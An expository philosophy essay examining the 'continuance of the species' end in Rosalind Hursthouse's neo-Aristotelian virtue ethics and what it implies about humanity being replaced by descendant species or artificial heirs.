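# Continuance of the species as an end in Rosalind Hursthouse's virtue ethics

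## The four ends by which Hursthouse evaluates living things

Virtue ethics is one of the three major approaches in normative ethics, the study of how people ought to live and act. Deontology centres on duties and rules, consequentialism on the results of actions, and virtue ethics on character. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003) gives the example of someone who plainly needs help. A utilitarian would point out that helping will maximise well-being, a deontologist that it accords with a moral rule, and a virtue ethicist that it would be charitable or benevolent. Virtue ethicists must then explain what makes charity a virtue and ruthlessness a vice.

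Rosalind Hursthouse (born 1943) wrote *On Virtue Ethics* (1999), one of the first systematic treatments of modern virtue ethics. The third and final part of the book sets out a form of ethical naturalism, which she describes as "the enterprise of basing ethics in some way on considerations of human nature". She argues that we judge whether a plant or an animal is a good specimen of its kind by how well its features serve certain ends, and that we can test human character traits against the same ends. For social animals there are four: individual survival, the continuance of the species, characteristic enjoyment and freedom from pain, and the good functioning of the social group.

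Of the four ends, the continuance of the species bears most directly on humanity's future. It raises two questions about replacement, in which humanity disappears and other beings take its place. Does this end give an individual reasons to preserve humanity against replacement? And does welcoming replacement show a defect in a person's will, or in her practical reason (the capacity to see considerations as reasons and act on them)? Hursthouse did not write about replacement, so what her theory implies about it must be inferred, and the inference depends on what sort of judgement the four ends belong to.

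### Good of its kind

Hursthouse built on the work of Philippa Foot, the British moral philosopher whose *Natural Goodness* (2001) sets out the same general view. Copp and Sobel (2004), in *Morality and Virtue*, note that most of Foot's account was still unpublished when Hursthouse's book appeared. They treat Hursthouse's much more specific version as one way of completing Foot's framework.

Hursthouse and Foot both start from a point about grammar that Peter Geach made in 1956. We can tell that a thing is red without knowing what it is, but we cannot tell whether it is large, because an animal that is large for a mouse may be small for a rat. "Large" is an attributive adjective, one that takes its standard from the noun it goes with, and Geach held that "good" is another. A feature that makes a knife good may be useless in a pencil. Settegast, in *Good Reasons and Natural Ends*, gives the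 example of a mildewed cactus, which may be fine as an eccentric art project but is a poor cactus. So the standard for a good wolf comes from what wolves are, and Hursthouse and Foot think that "good human being" works the same way.

The grammatical point leaves open which noun should set the standard, since every individual belongs to many kinds. Copp and Sobel object that the reader of Hursthouse's book is a rational agent, a sentient being and a mammal as well as a human being, and they find no argument in the book for giving the species priority. Settegast collects some replies. A lion is a good mammal only by being a good lion, so the wider kind adds no standard of its own. Local groups serve a function within human life, so their standards derive from the human ones. Hursthouse thinks the concept of a "person", understood simply as a self-conscious being, contains too little to yield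 the standards we use in judging people.

The reply about mammals is convincing. The one about persons is less so, because it appeals to our existing practice of ethical evaluation and will not persuade somebody who wants to revise that practice. Hursthouse's choice of the human species over personhood is the one that matters most for replacement. A standard drawn from personhood would apply equally to human beings and to any successors who were persons, but she draws both her standard and the ends from the human species.

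### Judgements about a kind that are not statistics

If the standard for a good wolf comes from what wolves are, we need a way to describe what wolves are. For this, Foot relied on "The Representation of Life", a paper by the American philosopher Michael Thompson. Thompson drew attention to sentences common in field guides and nature programmes, such as "the beaver builds dams" and "the American black bear hibernates in winter". He called them natural-historical judgments. They have the form "the S is F" or "the S does F", where S is a kind of living thing, and together they describe its life form, the way of living characteristic of that kind.

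A natural-historical judgment is a general claim but not a statistical one. Roy (2017), in *Virtue Ethics for Relational Beings*, repeats Elizabeth Anscombe's example that human beings have thirty-two teeth, which is true even though the average number of teeth in adult mouths is certainly lower. Missing teeth count as a shortfall measured against the judgment, not as a refutation of it. Thompson's formula for the inference is that from "the S is F" and "this S is not F", we may conclude that this S is defective in not being F. For example, if beavers build dams and this beaver does not, something is wrong with this beaver.

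Foot used "natural goodness" for the goodness a living thing has as a member of its own kind, and "natural defect" for the corresponding fault. She contrasted natural goodness with secondary goodness, which depends on the interests of something else. A horse has secondary goodness if it carries riders the way they like. Soil can be good for growing basil, but it would be odd to call it good apart from any living thing that uses it.

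She also saw that Thompson's formula is too broad, because a characteristic feature bears on whether an individual is good or defective only if the feature has a function. A peacock's bright tail attracts a mate, so a peacock without one is defective. But a blue tit without the blue patch on its head is merely unusual, assuming that the patch does nothing for the bird's development, survival or reproduction.

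Copp and Sobel think that this still ties goodness too closely to what is characteristic. For example, a snail might have a much stronger shell than other snails without the shell being any heavier, or be quick enough to outrun one of its predators. Such snails would be atypical but no worse for it. Copp and Sobel conclude that a shell's goodness depends on how well it protects the snail, even if it differs from the textbook description. The objection is sound against a crude version of the view. It also shows why a naturalist needs to say explicitly what an organism's features are for, which Hursthouse tries to do with her list of ends.

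### Building the scheme

Hursthouse begins with plants. Botanists and gardeners evaluate a plant's parts, such as roots and leaves, and its processes, such as taking up water. A part or process is good if it contributes to the plant's survival and to the continuance of its species. On Roy's reading, the same pattern probably fits sponges and barnacles.

Most animals also act. A lettuce turns light into food without doing anything, but a hawk has to see a field mouse, swoop and catch it. Animals contribute to the continuance of their species in more elaborate ways than plants do, by courting, laying and guarding eggs, and bringing food to their young. So Hursthouse evaluates behaviour as well as parts and processes, starting at "some indeterminate point" on the way up from the simplest creatures.

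Animals that behave have at least a minimal psychology, so their emotions and desires are evaluated too. An animal with perfect teeth and a perfect stomach is still defective if it does not want to eat, as is one that does not fear its predators or lives in terror of its prey. An animal with a psychology can also be well or badly off in a way no plant can, so Hursthouse adds characteristic enjoyment and freedom from pain as another end.

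Hursthouse judges an animal's pleasures and pains by what is characteristic of its species, rather than counting them as a utilitarian would. Roy reports her example of a dog that cannot feel pain, which is no better as a dog for that and probably worse, since pain warns animals of injury. Painful birth does not make an animal defective either, as long as the pain is within the usual range for its species.

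For animals that live in groups, Hursthouse adds a fourth end, the good functioning of the social group, which she defines in terms of the other three. A group functions well when it helps its members to survive, to contribute to the continuance of the species, and to enjoy what members of that species characteristically enjoy without undue pain. She applies this end mainly to behaviour, emotions and desires, and admits that she does not know enough animal physiology to be sure that we judge any bodily part by it.

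The table sets out the result, with the human case, which needs separate explanation, in the bottom row.

| Kind of living thing | Aspects we evaluate | Ends we evaluate them by |
|---|---|---|
| Plants | Parts; bodily processes | Individual survival; continuance of the species |
| Animals with a psychology | Parts; bodily processes; behaviour; emotions and desires | The plant's two ends, plus characteristic enjoyment and freedom from pain |
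| Social animals | Parts; bodily processes; behaviour; emotions and desires | All of the above, plus the good functioning of the social group |
| Human beings, ethically | Emotions and desires; behaviour from inclination; action from reason | The same four ends as for other social animals |

Foot evaluates every living thing by a shorter list of ends: development, self-maintenance and reproduction, which are roughly the ends that Hursthouse keeps for plants. Roy grants that Foot's version is simpler and gives her a stronger argument against someone who rejects morality outright, since nearly everyone accepts that people need to stay alive. He still prefers Hursthouse's because, if some species have emotional and social needs, a theory that starts from the nature of a species ought to take account of them. For Hursthouse, continuance of the species is one of two ends for a plant and one of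 four for a wolf, and nothing in her scheme ranks it above the other three.

### A wolf, and why the ends work together

A wolf, for example, is a social animal that hunts in packs. Its jaws and legs are parts, and weak jaws are a defect because they make it harder for the wolf to feed itself and its young. Digestion and milk production are bodily processes. A mother whose milk fails is defective with respect to the continuance of the species, even if she stays fit. The wolf's behaviour includes hunting with the pack, grooming and play. Its emotions and desires should include an appetite for the right food and fear of the right dangers.

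A healthy wolf that hangs back whenever the pack hunts and then eats what the others kill does very well by the end of individual survival, perhaps better than the wolves that risk a kick from the prey. But wolves, pups included, depend on the pack's hunting for food, and a pack in which many members behaved this way would fail to feed them. Hursthouse counts staying out of the hunt, not grooming others and refusing to play as defects in social animals. The idle wolf is therefore defective, although its idleness serves one of the four ends.

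For this reason she does more than evaluate an animal on each end separately. Settegast, who locates this account on pages 197 to 205 of *On Virtue Ethics*, reads her as asking whether an individual's features allow it to realise all the ends of its kind jointly. The ends depend on one another. Pain helps keep a dog alive, and life in the pack helps each wolf survive, raise young and enjoy itself. The ends also limit one another. An alarm call exposes the caller to the predator, so a vet who cared only about that one patient might disapprove of it, as Copp and Sobel remark. Hursthouse would presumably count it as a good trait because it benefits the group.

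If that is right, the continuance of the species alone cannot determine whether a disposition is good either. A disposition that ruined the life of the group would not be good merely because it produced more offspring, just as the idle wolf's disposition is not good merely because it keeps the wolf fed.

According to Moral Apologetics' *John Hare's God's Command, Section 4.4.2, "Good Roots and Good Wolves"*, a summary of part of a book by the philosopher John Hare, Hursthouse concedes that her scheme sometimes leaves it indeterminate whether an individual is, overall, a good member of its kind. She also concedes that an individual with a perfect endowment may live badly because its circumstances are bad, as when a good wolf starves in a ruined forest.

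Copp and Sobel take Hursthouse to be claiming scientific standing for her list of four ends, and they reply that different biologists would draw up different lists. An evolutionary biologist might say that an animal functions well when it maximises its expected genetic contribution to later generations, which often means favouring close relatives over the species as a whole. A naturalist might prefer the traits that parrots show in their historical range, even if parrots with those traits do badly in a new habitat.

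Settegast denies that Hursthouse is doing biology. He reads her as describing how we already evaluate living things, in the hope that the comparison will make the structure of ethical evaluation easier to see. She rejects the idea that ethology or sociobiology could supply an ethics. Instead she borrows Otto Neurath's image of a ship whose crew replace its planks one by one while at sea. We examine each of our ethical beliefs in the light of the others, without a standpoint outside them all. This answers the complaint that she has misreported the science, but it raises a problem that Copp and Sobel identify. If we choose the list of ends partly by how we already judge people, the analogy with animals may clarify that way of judging, but it cannot defend it against someone who disputes it. The most contested question in the literature on Hursthouse is still where the four ends would then get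 their authority over a rational agent.

### What changes with human beings

Although human beings are social animals like wolves, Hursthouse thinks that rationality makes a large difference to how the scheme applies to humans in three places.

Rationality adds action from reason to the aspects evaluated in human beings. Other animals act from inclination. Human beings sometimes do too, but they can also act for reasons, and Hursthouse holds that we call people good or bad mainly for their actions from reason.

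Bodily health does not count in judging whether someone is a good or bad human being. A bad knee or poor digestion counts against a wolf as a wolf, but in a human being it is only a physical defect. According to Settegast, the rationale at pages 206 to 208 is that ethical evaluation covers only what reason and choice can in principle shape, and that upbringing can shape a person's fears, desires and reasons for acting in a way that it cannot shape the liver. Foot similarly says that to call someone a good human being is to evaluate the rational will.

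The theory clearly needs some such restriction if it is not to treat disability as a moral failing. Roy remains uneasy, remarking that every reader should find it jarring to base moral judgement on talk of human defect, and that Hursthouse, Foot and Thompson all leave the charge of ableism unanswered. Settegast reports a more structural objection from the German philosopher Christoph Halbig, that the continuity between natural and ethical evaluation is broken if health matters for every other living thing but not for us. Settegast replies that the scheme already varies between plants, solitary animals and social animals, and that Hursthouse needs only a family resemblance between them. That reply seems fair, as long as no one takes the way we evaluate wolves as proof of how we should evaluate humans.

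Rationality adds no fifth end, which is surprising because each earlier step up in complexity added one. Hursthouse considers two traditional candidates (around p. 218). She rejects preparing the soul for the afterlife because it takes us out of naturalism into the supernatural, and the life of contemplation that Aristotle favoured because "even philosophers have baulked at" it. Roy finds her argument too quick. He defends a version of contemplation as an end, and argues from the psychological effects of solitary confinement that recognition by other people should be another. In *Character and Environment*, Ronald Sandler proposes meaningfulness, the acquisition and transmission of knowledge, and autonomy as further ends.

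The dispute bears on replacement, though none of these authors makes the connection. If knowledge were a separate end, a person might weigh its growth against the continuance of the species and claim that human nature itself permitted the trade. Because Hursthouse's list does not include that end, that person would have to show how their attitude serves survival, the species, enjoyment and the social group.

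### "A rational way"

Natural-historical judgments are hard to extend to human beings. A description of how wolves hunt and rear their pups will fit nearly every wolf, but human beings rear children in households of every shape and enjoy things as different as opera, boxing and silence. Beyond a few commonplaces, it seems impossible to list what "the human being" does. And when people do live in some settled way, we can ask whether they ought to go on like that, and change it if we think not. Hursthouse accepts all this. She says that nature determines how the other animals should be, but that we will no longer accept the idea that it could determine how we should be.

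Her solution (p. 222) is to describe the characteristic human way of going on more generally, as "a rational way". By this she means "any way that we can rightly see as good", that is, as something we have reason to do. Our characteristic enjoyments are then those that reason can rightly endorse. Many ways of bringing up children might qualify, and a custom does not qualify merely because everybody follows it.

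The word "rightly" separates what is characteristic of human beings from what is typical of them. In other species the two nearly always coincide. Roy mentions the exception of a species that survives mostly in zoos and hardly breeds there. To judge whether mating is characteristic of that species, we would look at the few members still living free. Human beings have no such population. Hursthouse thinks that few people live in the characteristically human way, and she finds this unsurprising, since hardly anyone supposes that most human beings are good ones. So no survey of opinion could settle whether an attitude towards humanity's future is characteristically human in her sense, because an attitude that nearly everyone holds, such as welcoming replacement, may still be wrong.

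Copp and Sobel object that Hursthouse's formula is close to empty. A deer ought to be swift because deer escape predators by running, whereas the formula apparently implies only that a human being ought to do whatever she can rightly see herself as having reason to do. On its own, the formula would indeed give no guidance. Hursthouse answers that the four ends still limit which traits can count as virtues.

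### The virtue criterion

Hursthouse uses the four ends to explain the second of three claims that make up what she calls Plato's requirement on the virtues: that the virtues benefit their possessor, that they make their possessor a good human being, and that these two facts are connected. Her fullest statement of the second claim is on page 224, which Copp and Sobel quote. A person is good, ethically speaking, to the extent that the aspects of her that ethics judges "foster the four ends appropriate to a social animal", and do so "in the way characteristic of the species".

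Applied to character traits, this gives the virtue criterion, which has a stronger and a weaker wording. On the stronger, a virtue must conduce to the four ends. On the weaker, it must not be inimical to them. A love of music, for example, probably neither helps nor harms the continuance of the species, so by that end it passes the weaker test and fails the stronger. The two wordings are compatible if we remember that the ends work jointly. A trait might then qualify by serving the ends taken together while damaging none of them, without having to promote each one. This is a reconstruction, but it fits the way she treats the wolf. The choice of wording also affects how far the continuance of the species limits which traits can be virtues. A trait that doesn't affect humanity's survival passes the weaker test, while one that works against it risks failing both.

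Some familiar virtues clearly serve these ends. Foot observes that human life depends on some confidence that a stranger who finds us asleep will not think it all right to kill us or take our tools. People can have that confidence where others are just, and it serves both individual survival and the life of the group. Honesty makes trust possible, and with it friendship, which most people would include in an account of human enjoyment. Hursthouse herself chooses a harder case, a benevolence that ignores species boundaries. She doubts that it would serve the continuance of the species or the good functioning of the social group.

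Hursthouse requires that a trait serve the four ends "in the way characteristic of the species." The characteristic human way is a rational one, so to be a virtue, a human trait must not only serve the ends but do so through reasons that really are reasons. *On Virtue Ethics 10*, a reader's summary of her tenth chapter, gives the example of piety. Atheists may agree that piety holds communities together and comforts the pious but still deny that it is a virtue, because they think the pious act on considerations that are not reasons at all.

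The criterion also applies to character traits and not directly to single acts or opinions. The same summary gives vegetarianism as an example. Hursthouse's naturalism can support the premise that temperance is a virtue, but deciding whether eating meat is intemperate for a particular person takes a further argument about that person's life and motives. Evaluating the hope for humanity's replacement takes the same two steps. A person might welcome humanity's disappearance out of despair, contempt for other people, or sincere concern for whoever comes next. These are different traits, and the four ends could count against one and not another, even if each person expresses the hope in the same words.

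## What continuance of the species means, and whether a successor could supply it

The virtue criterion tests a character trait partly by whether it serves the continuance of the species, a phrase that can mean several things. A she-wolf who feeds her pups contributes to the continuance of wolves, and a park ranger who protects the last pack in a region contributes to it in another sense. The difference hardly matters while a species thrives, because wolves keep their species going by rearing pups, but it matters a great deal when we ask whether beings of another kind could take humanity's place.

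### Four readings of the phrase

On the rearing reading, the end consists in what individuals do to produce the next generation: courting, mating, bearing young, and feeding and protecting them. Each generation achieves this end or fails to, regardless of what happens in the distant future.

On the persistence reading, the end is for the species as a whole to last as long as possible. A trait in wolves, for example, is good to the extent that it prolongs the species' existence.

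The description reading starts from Thompson's idea of a life form. If an account of how wolves live stopped at the death of a single wolf, it would leave out where wolves come from. Any complete description therefore includes reproduction, which is called "continuance of the species."

On the value reading, the existence of the species is itself good, so anyone who can promote it has a reason to do so, much as a utilitarian has a reason to promote happiness.

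Suppose the last wolves on earth live on an island that the sea will cover in two hundred years. They are healthy and raise plenty of pups. On the rearing reading, they do everything that good wolves do. On the description reading, our account of the wolf needs no revision. On the persistence reading, the end will not be achieved, even though nothing is wrong with any of the wolves. On the value reading, a passing sailor has a reason to take some of them to the mainland.

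Someone could hold more than one of these readings. The description reading explains why reproduction belongs to the standard, and the rearing reading specifies what an individual must do to meet it. The value reading is harder to combine with the others because it ranks states of the world, while Hursthouse's scheme evaluates individual living things.

### Which readings Hursthouse's text supports

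The rearing reading has the clearest support. Roy quotes Hursthouse's remark that for most animals, contributing to the continuance of the species "involves a great deal more than just, so to speak, the scattering of seeds" (p. 199), and her examples are all things parents do. Her definition of a well-functioning social group (p. 201) mentions its members' "characteristic contribution to the continuance of the species". A contribution is something an individual makes, and "characteristic" restricts it to the way members of that species make it. Roy uses "reproduction" and "the continuance of the species" interchangeably, so he evidently thinks Hursthouse has much the same function in mind as Foot.

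The description reading also fits, although it draws more on Thompson and Foot than on Hursthouse's own wording. She applies this end to every living thing from plants upwards, which makes sense if describing how a kind of organism lives requires explaining how new members of the kind come about.

The persistence reading is right that "the continuance of the species" means more than producing a litter of pups, and that no single wolf could bring it about. Hursthouse (2009), in *Virtue Ethics vs. Rule-Consequentialism*, restates the end as "the continuance of the human species", which again concerns the kind and not only the next generation. But none of the passages that Roy and Settegast quote mentions how long the species should continue, and her treatment of individuals counts against adding "for as long as possible". She allows that a good wolf may starve in a ruined forest, so a wolf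 is presumably no worse as a wolf if its species is about to die out.

The word "characteristic" also fits badly with the idea of maximum duration. Land (2019), in *Function and Goodness in the Work of Philippa Foot*, discusses a deer that escapes its predators by camouflage instead of speed, an example he borrows from Reid Blackman. Land argues that Foot must treat the camouflage's contribution to survival as accidental, because deer escape by running and only a trait that contributes in the right way has a function. Hursthouse's phrase seems to impose a similar limit. If the end were the longest possible run for the species, it wouldn't matter how its members achieved it. Woodcock (2018), in *Aristotelian Naturalism vs. Mutants, Aliens, and the Great Red Dragon*, warns that Foot's view would lose its Aristotelian basis if it counted every trait that improves reproduction as beneficial.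 The persistence reading therefore supports only the modest claim that the kind goes on because its members contribute in their own way.

Hursthouse's text gives the value reading the least support. According to Settegast, she does not offer the four ends as motivating reasons. Someone who keeps a promise does it because she promised. Her action contributes to the four ends because acting on good reasons does, even if she isn't thinking of them. Settegast calls this an "essential finality", a direction that rational action has without anyone intending it.

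Hursthouse's treatment of pleasure supports the same conclusion. She refuses to add up an animal's pleasures as separate goods, so it would be strange for her to treat the existence of a species as a quantity to promote. Her view that "good" takes its standard from a noun raises a further problem, since it is unclear which noun would supply the standard for calling a world with wolves better than a world without them. A person may still value humanity's existence, but the list of ends doesn't include that value.

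### Aristotle on reproduction

Hursthouse's two ends for plants, individual survival and the continuance of the species, have a close precedent in Aristotle. In *De Anima* II.4 he gives two matching functions, using food and reproducing, to the most basic kind of soul, which plants share with animals and people. He calls reproduction the most natural function of any living thing that is fully developed and unimpaired, except for creatures he believed to arise spontaneously. On his account, animals and plants produce others of their own kind so that they may share, as far as they can, in the eternal and the divine. A perishable thing cannot last forever as the same individual, but it can last in something like itself, which is one with it in form though not in number.

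This is closest to the rearing and description readings taken together. Aristotle starts with what an individual does, and nothing in the passage suggests that oxen breed for the benefit of oxen in general. But he also requires the offspring to have the same form as the parent. In the *Metaphysics* he repeats that man begets man, and he treats the horse that sires a mule as an exception that is contrary to nature. By this standard a successor to humanity would have to share the human form, not merely come after us or owe its existence to us.

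Aristotle had little need to separate the four readings, because he thought that animal kinds had always existed and always would. An animal that reared its young well could not belong to a kind that was about to vanish or slowly turning into another. Hursthouse keeps the two functions and leaves out the eternal and the divine, which fits her refusal to admit supernatural ends. But she writes after Darwin, when nobody can take the permanence of species for granted.

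### Natural selection and the good of the species

Some biologists used to explain animal behaviour by its benefit to a group or species. In 1962 the zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards argued that animals hold back from breeding so that their group does not exhaust its food. The biologist George C. Williams replied in 1966 that such restraint would rarely last. An animal that bred freely among restrained neighbours would leave more offspring than them, and its descendants would come to outnumber theirs. Biologists still dispute how much selection between groups can achieve, but few think that traits generally evolve for the good of a species.

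When male lions take over a pride, they often kill the cubs they find there. The mothers then become fertile again sooner, and the new males father cubs of their own. The behaviour can spread even though it leaves the species with fewer surviving cubs. Since lions characteristically do things that work against the continuance of lions, a critic might say that Hursthouse has turned the discredited biological theory that traits evolve for the good of the species into a standard of goodness.

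The objection is strongest against the persistence reading, on which killing cubs should count as a defect in almost any male lion. It has less force against the rearing reading, on which the lion's behaviour need not benefit lions in general. A male lion contributes by siring cubs and defending them against the next males to arrive. A critic could still fairly ask whether he contributes to anything except his own line.

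Thompson's reply is more general. As Woodcock reports it, Thompson denies that natural-historical judgments are empirical claims of the kind evolutionary biologists make. They are part of how we organise many observations into a picture of one kind of living thing. For example, "the she-wolf suckles her pups" describes the part milk plays in the life of wolves, not which ancestors left more descendants. William Harvey could explain in 1628 what the heart does in a living body, more than two centuries before Darwin published his theory.

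This reply answers the charge that Hursthouse relies on a false theory of selection, since she needs no theory of selection. But it doesn't resolve the case of the lions. Someone who describes the life of lions must still decide whether killing cubs belongs in the description, and a selective explanation of the killing doesn't settle that either way.

Hursthouse (2012), in *Human Nature and Aristotelian Virtue Ethics*, answers four objections drawn from evolution. One comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, and she had heard the other three at conferences. According to two of the four, evolutionary biology has undercut the concept of human nature, and she argues that it has not. In a common version of this objection, which Kirkham (2013) sets out in *Transcending Our Biology*, biologists no longer define a species by essential characteristics that all and only its members share, so there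 is no human essence on which to base an ethics.

One possible answer draws on a textbook that Hursthouse cites in her notes, by the philosophers of biology Kim Sterelny and Paul Griffiths. They call a trait monomorphic when it takes the same form in every "normal" individual, as the number of legs does in human beings. Biologists can therefore use the idea of what is normal in a species without needing an essence. Kirkham argues instead that the account of human nature virtue ethicists need is evaluative from the start, so the absence of an essence in biology does not refute it.

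Since Hursthouse does not derive ethics from biology, the failure of a theory about how traits evolve does not refute the second end. But she remains open to correction about the facts. Woodcock quotes two defenders of Foot's view, Daniel Groll and Micah Lott, who insist that learning about a life form "requires actual fieldwork", such as watching bobcats to find out how they live.

Bernard Williams's objection concerns all four ends. He thought Darwin had removed any reason to expect human needs and capacities to fit together, so a life that served the species might well leave people unhappy, and a happy life might do nothing for the species. According to Settegast, Hursthouse replies that we cannot settle this from history, because we interpret it through our existing ethical beliefs. Anyone who deliberates about how to live assumes that some way of living could work. *A summary of Chapter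 11 Objectivity*, a reader's account of her final chapter, complains that she rejects Williams's view because it is too depressing, not because it is false. That is a little unfair, since she argues that ethical thought would lose its point if he were right. But her argument shows what we must assume when we deliberate, and that assumption could be mistaken.

### Why she does not use the replication of genes

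Settegast reports that Hursthouse considers replacing the continuance of the species with the copying of genes, which biologists use to explain traits. She rejects this standard, as she rejects the concept of a person, because it is too thin to capture how we actually evaluate living things. *A summary of Chapter 11 Objectivity* presents her position as a distinction between Aristotelian and Darwinian evaluation. The Aristotelian kind has its own standard, so Darwin's theory cannot show that it is mistaken.

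According to Land, an organism belongs to several kinds at once. Its work as a member of a biological kind is to spread its genes, while the work of a non-human organism as a member of its species, in the neo-Aristotelian sense, is to survive and reproduce. A wolf might do well as a member of one kind and badly as a member of the other. Land thinks the real question for Foot is why we should evaluate the wolf as a member of its species. Some of Foot's followers answer that the two evaluations do not compete, or that biologists must already see an organism as a member of a life form before they can recognise it as alive at all. Land prefers two other answers. One is that an organism belongs to the other kinds only because it belongs to its species. The other is that a living thing can benefit or suffer harm, which gives us a reason to evaluate it as the kind of living thing it is.

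A man who fathers several hundred children through fertility clinics and raises none of them does superbly by the standard of copying genes, but hardly anyone would call him an outstanding human being on that account. The standard also gives a strange result for replacement, since a machine that stored and copied human genomes for a million years would satisfy it completely with no human being alive. Hursthouse's end at least concerns living members of the species.

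### Four ways for humanity to end

The verdicts in the table are inferences from the four readings, not Hursthouse's own. A daughter species is one descended from an earlier species.

| Reading | Extinction with no successor | Slow evolution into a daughter species | Peaceful dwindling, with artificial heirs to human culture | Violent takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rearing | Fails with the last generation | Satisfied in every generation | Fails as people stop having children | Fails |
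| Persistence | Fails | Depends on where one species ends and the next begins | Fails | Fails |
| Description | Human reproduction stops | Satisfied, while the description gradually changes | Human reproduction stops, and the heirs need a description of their own | Human reproduction stops |
| Value | A loss | A loss only if the value belongs strictly to *Homo sapiens* | A loss, which other values might outweigh | A loss |

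The species can fail to continue without anyone being at fault. If an asteroid killed everyone next year and left no successor, the species would not continue on any reading, yet the people it killed might have been excellent parents. Hursthouse would presumably see them as she sees the good wolf in the ruined forest. Continuance is a standard for judging traits, and a person's traits can meet it even when circumstances defeat everyone's efforts.

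A daughter species is the only successor that could satisfy the end. Over a million years, humanity's descendants might change so much that a biologist would class them as a separate species. Each generation would still have borne and reared children of its own kind, so the rearing reading would be satisfied throughout.

Woodcock's example of mutants tests whether the description reading gives the same answer. The peacock's bright tail must have first appeared in birds whose kind did not yet characteristically have one. It seems wrong to call those birds defective, since the same feature later became a mark of a good peacock. Foot seems to accept the response that a natural-historical judgment holds only for a particular stage in a species' history. Woodcock finds this unattractive because it makes a beneficial mutation a defect at first. He thinks defenders do better to say that we revise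 the description as we come to understand the species differently. Small wings are a fault in a bird we take to be a flier, but they are a sensible use of resources in the emu once we see it as a flightless bird.

He adds that some mutations are easier to fit in than others. A meerkat with a louder alarm call does what meerkats already do, only better. The first vervet monkey to give a special call for eagles was doing something new, and it is less clear whether it was a better vervet or the beginning of a different way of life. If the difference between extending a life form and starting another is unclear for an alarm call, it will be unclear at many points in a million years of human descent. Unlike the rearing reading, the persistence reading needs a line between the old species and the new, and there doesn't seem to be one in nature.

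### Artificial heirs to human culture

Suppose people have fewer children each century until no humans are left, while machines that learned from them go on speaking human languages, playing human music and running human institutions. Nobody is killed, and the last people live comfortably. Someone might say that humanity has continued in the way that matters.

Kirkham discusses a claim that could support this. Some critics of appeals to human nature say that human beings have "transcended our biology", because we pass on culture through language as no other animal does. On this view, facts about us as a biological species have little to do with ethics. Kirkham agrees that a purely scientific account of human beings could not yield ethical conclusions, and welcomes the criticism for that reason, but concludes that we need an evaluative account, which is still an account of what it is to be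 a good human being. The importance of culture in human life doesn't show that whatever carries on the culture is human.

People continue their species partly by teaching their children to speak, cook and keep promises, so in Hursthouse's scheme passing on culture is part of the characteristically human way of rearing young, though not itself an end. If humans died out and machines inherited our culture, the machines would have received much of what parents give their children, but the human species would not have continued.

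Supporters of artificial heirs can draw a better argument from her account of the human way of living as "a rational way". People have found many ways to raise a family that no other animal uses, so they might come to see making machines as one more way of continuing the species. But reason changes how we serve the four ends without replacing them. Adoption and fertility treatment are new ways of bringing up human beings, while making machines as our heirs would not continue the human species.

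The value reading leaves more room for a successor. A person who valued the species because it produces music, friendship and knowledge might decide that machines would produce them as well. But she would then be valuing music, friendship and knowledge, and the species only as their source. She might be right to do so, but she would not have shown that a successor satisfies the end on Hursthouse's list.

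For the continuance of the species, it makes no difference whether machines kill people or outlive them. But a violent takeover damages the other three ends too, since it destroys individual lives, causes terror and pain, and breaks up the groups in which people live. Anyone who carried it out or helped with it would also be unjust. In the peaceful case those three ends may be well served for a long time, at least until the last old people have no younger ones to look after them. Only the continuance of the species counts against the peaceful outcome from the beginning, so its exact meaning matters most when nobody gets hurt.

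### Persons and aliens

A defender of machine successors may prefer to avoid the word "species." If the machines are self-conscious and can act for reasons, they are persons, and perhaps what ought to continue is a world with persons in it.

Hursthouse's complaint that "person" is too thin a concept also applies here. If we knew only that a being was self-conscious, we could not tell how to raise it, what it should fear, or whether it needs friends. It might live alone, never age, or be manufactured. Continuance of the species would have no clear meaning for such a being, because we would not know whether its kind had parents and offspring. Settegast reports that Hursthouse, in a 2012 paper, treats personhood as part of how human beings develop, so that we judge someone as a person by human standards.

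Woodcock raises a problem for this view by imagining Martians who reason much as we do. It would seem odd if an ethical theory had no bearing on whether they ought to be just or honest. A naturalist could answer that the same norms bind every rational agent, but Woodcock points out that this would turn the theory into a version of Kant's ethics, in which human nature plays no part. He thinks the better answer is that each rational species has its own norms, which are likely to overlap where species live in similar ways. Martians who cooperate, for example, would need something like honesty. He cites Hursthouse among the naturalists who say explicitly that their standards are relative to the species.

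This answer does not imply that artificial successors would be bad. If they had a way of life of their own, they could be good members of their own kind, and perhaps honest and just by standards close to ours. But they would not continue the human species, any more than good Martians would.

It is also uncertain whether a machine could have natural goodness. In Foot's scheme, as Roy explains it, an artefact has only secondary goodness, so a machine that people built to carry on their culture would start out with only that. Perhaps machines that maintained and reproduced themselves over many generations would come to have a life form. Foot's examples of natural goodness are living things, and it is unclear from her theory how much like them a machine would have to be.

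The argument about "person" is also limited because it shows only that the concept cannot tell us which traits are virtues. Someone could accept this and still hold that the welfare of any self-conscious being matters. Whether that concern could justify preferring a successor is a question about benevolence, which the meaning of the second end doesn't answer.

### Who decides what counts as human

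The replies so far rely on the assumption that we know who belongs to the species, which Woodcock's third example challenges. Francis Dolarhyde, the murderer in Thomas Harris's novel *Red Dragon* (1981), believes he is turning into the Great Red Dragon of William Blake's painting. He says he began as a man and has become something more, and he thinks his victims count for as little as slugs. A theory that derives ethical norms from the human life form should let us say that he is a human being who has gone badly wrong.

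Woodcock argues that defenders of the view have trouble showing that Dolarhyde is human. The obvious evidence is biological, since he has human parents, a human body and human genes. But defenders dealt with the mutants by insisting that our descriptions of life forms are partly up to us and that biological facts do not dictate them. They cannot appeal to his capacity for reason either, because that leads back to Kant. If self-interpretation decides which life form a person belongs to, Dolarhyde can interpret himself as something other than human. So could a habitual liar who declared herself a "shmuman", a member of a kind for whom lying is normal. Woodcock says the liar is asking why she should consider herself a member of the human species, which differs from the more familiar question of why she should live by its norms.

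Woodcock does not discuss artificial successors, but his objection also applies to them. Dolarhyde tries to leave the species by redescribing himself, and a community that was dying out might try to bring its machines into the species by calling them its children and declaring them human. If that were enough, the last generation could always ensure the continuance of the species by declaration, and an end that is met whatever happens would not help us to evaluate anything. So a naturalist who wants the continuance of the species to rule out any outcome has to deny that people can settle membership by interpretation.

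This denial looks possible. Woodcock accuses naturalists of switching between two concepts of the human being, a biological one to keep Dolarhyde in the species and an interpretive one to explain away mutants. But who belongs to the species is a separate question from what a good member of it is like. A gardener can identify a seedling as an oak because it grew from an acorn, and then use a description of how oaks grow to judge whether it is healthy. In the same way, descent could determine that Dolarhyde is human while our understanding of human life determines that he is a bad human being. Settegast's reading is compatible with this. Although he says that human beings determine their own nature "to some extent" by choosing how to live, those choices do not change who their parents were.

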